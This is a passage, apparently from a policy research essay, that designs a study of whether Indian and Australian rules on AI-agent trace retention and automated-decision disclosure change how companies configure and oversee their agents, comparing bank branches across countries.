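Suppose a regional bank keeps its agents' full traces for 184 days in both Mumbai and Sydney, and a second bank in Sydney has no Indian branch but does the same. To satisfy the cautious reading of the Indian rule, the regional bank would need to keep Mumbai's traces for 366 days. The table shows how many days each explanation would add:

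| Explanation | Regional bank in Mumbai | Regional bank in Sydney | Bank with no Indian branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build once to the strictest rule | 182 | 182 | 0 |
| Configure by country | 182 | 0 | 0 |
| Change only documents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vendor changes its default | 182 | 182 | 182 |

Researchers usually measure a rule's effect by subtracting the change in a place without the rule from the change in a place with it. If the researchers compared only the regional bank's two branches, the result under "build once" would be 182 minus 182, or zero. They would conclude that the law had no effect when it had changed practice in two countries. They also need traces from the bank with no Indian branch to see what would have happened in Sydney without the Indian rule.

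A realistic study might recruit 20 companies with agents in both India and Australia, and match them by size, sector and software vendor with 20 companies that have agents only in Australia. The sample would include some shops and manufacturers as well as banks. Each month, the companies would export their settings for log retention, permissions and approval points directly from their systems, because managers who were asked about these settings may describe the official policy rather than what the software does.

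India published the rule in November 2025, so some companies may already have changed their settings, and old change records could show when. IMDA recommends that companies review an agent after certain triggers, including changes in compliance requirements. If companies record the trigger for each review, researchers could count how many settings changes followed a new law and how many followed a model update or a mistake.

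The researchers should also track a setting that the Indian rule doesn't mention, such as the refund limit. If the limit changed in Mumbai at the same time as log retention, the bank might just have been reviewing all its controls. The researchers should check for changes again when the Data Protection Board starts hearing complaints. Companies that ignored the rule in May 2027 but complied once the Board was working would be responding more to enforcement than to the rule itself.

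Settings alone don't prove that a branch oversees its agents well, so the researchers could ask each branch to produce the trace of a refund from 300 days earlier, and time the response. They could also compare branches' approvals using the rejection rates and decision times that IMDA suggests tracking.

Australia's duty to disclose automated decisions allows a different test, which is whether companies changed their agents as well as their privacy policies. A new privacy policy alone would show only basic compliance. A company might also change an agent if, for example, listing every automated decision made a manager uncomfortable with one of them.

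The hardest part would be getting the data. Companies that volunteer their settings are probably the ones that supervise their agents well, and vendors may not want to reveal how many customers never change a default. A financial supervisor could demand the same settings from a random sample of the firms it licenses, but not from businesses it doesn't license, such as the furniture shop.
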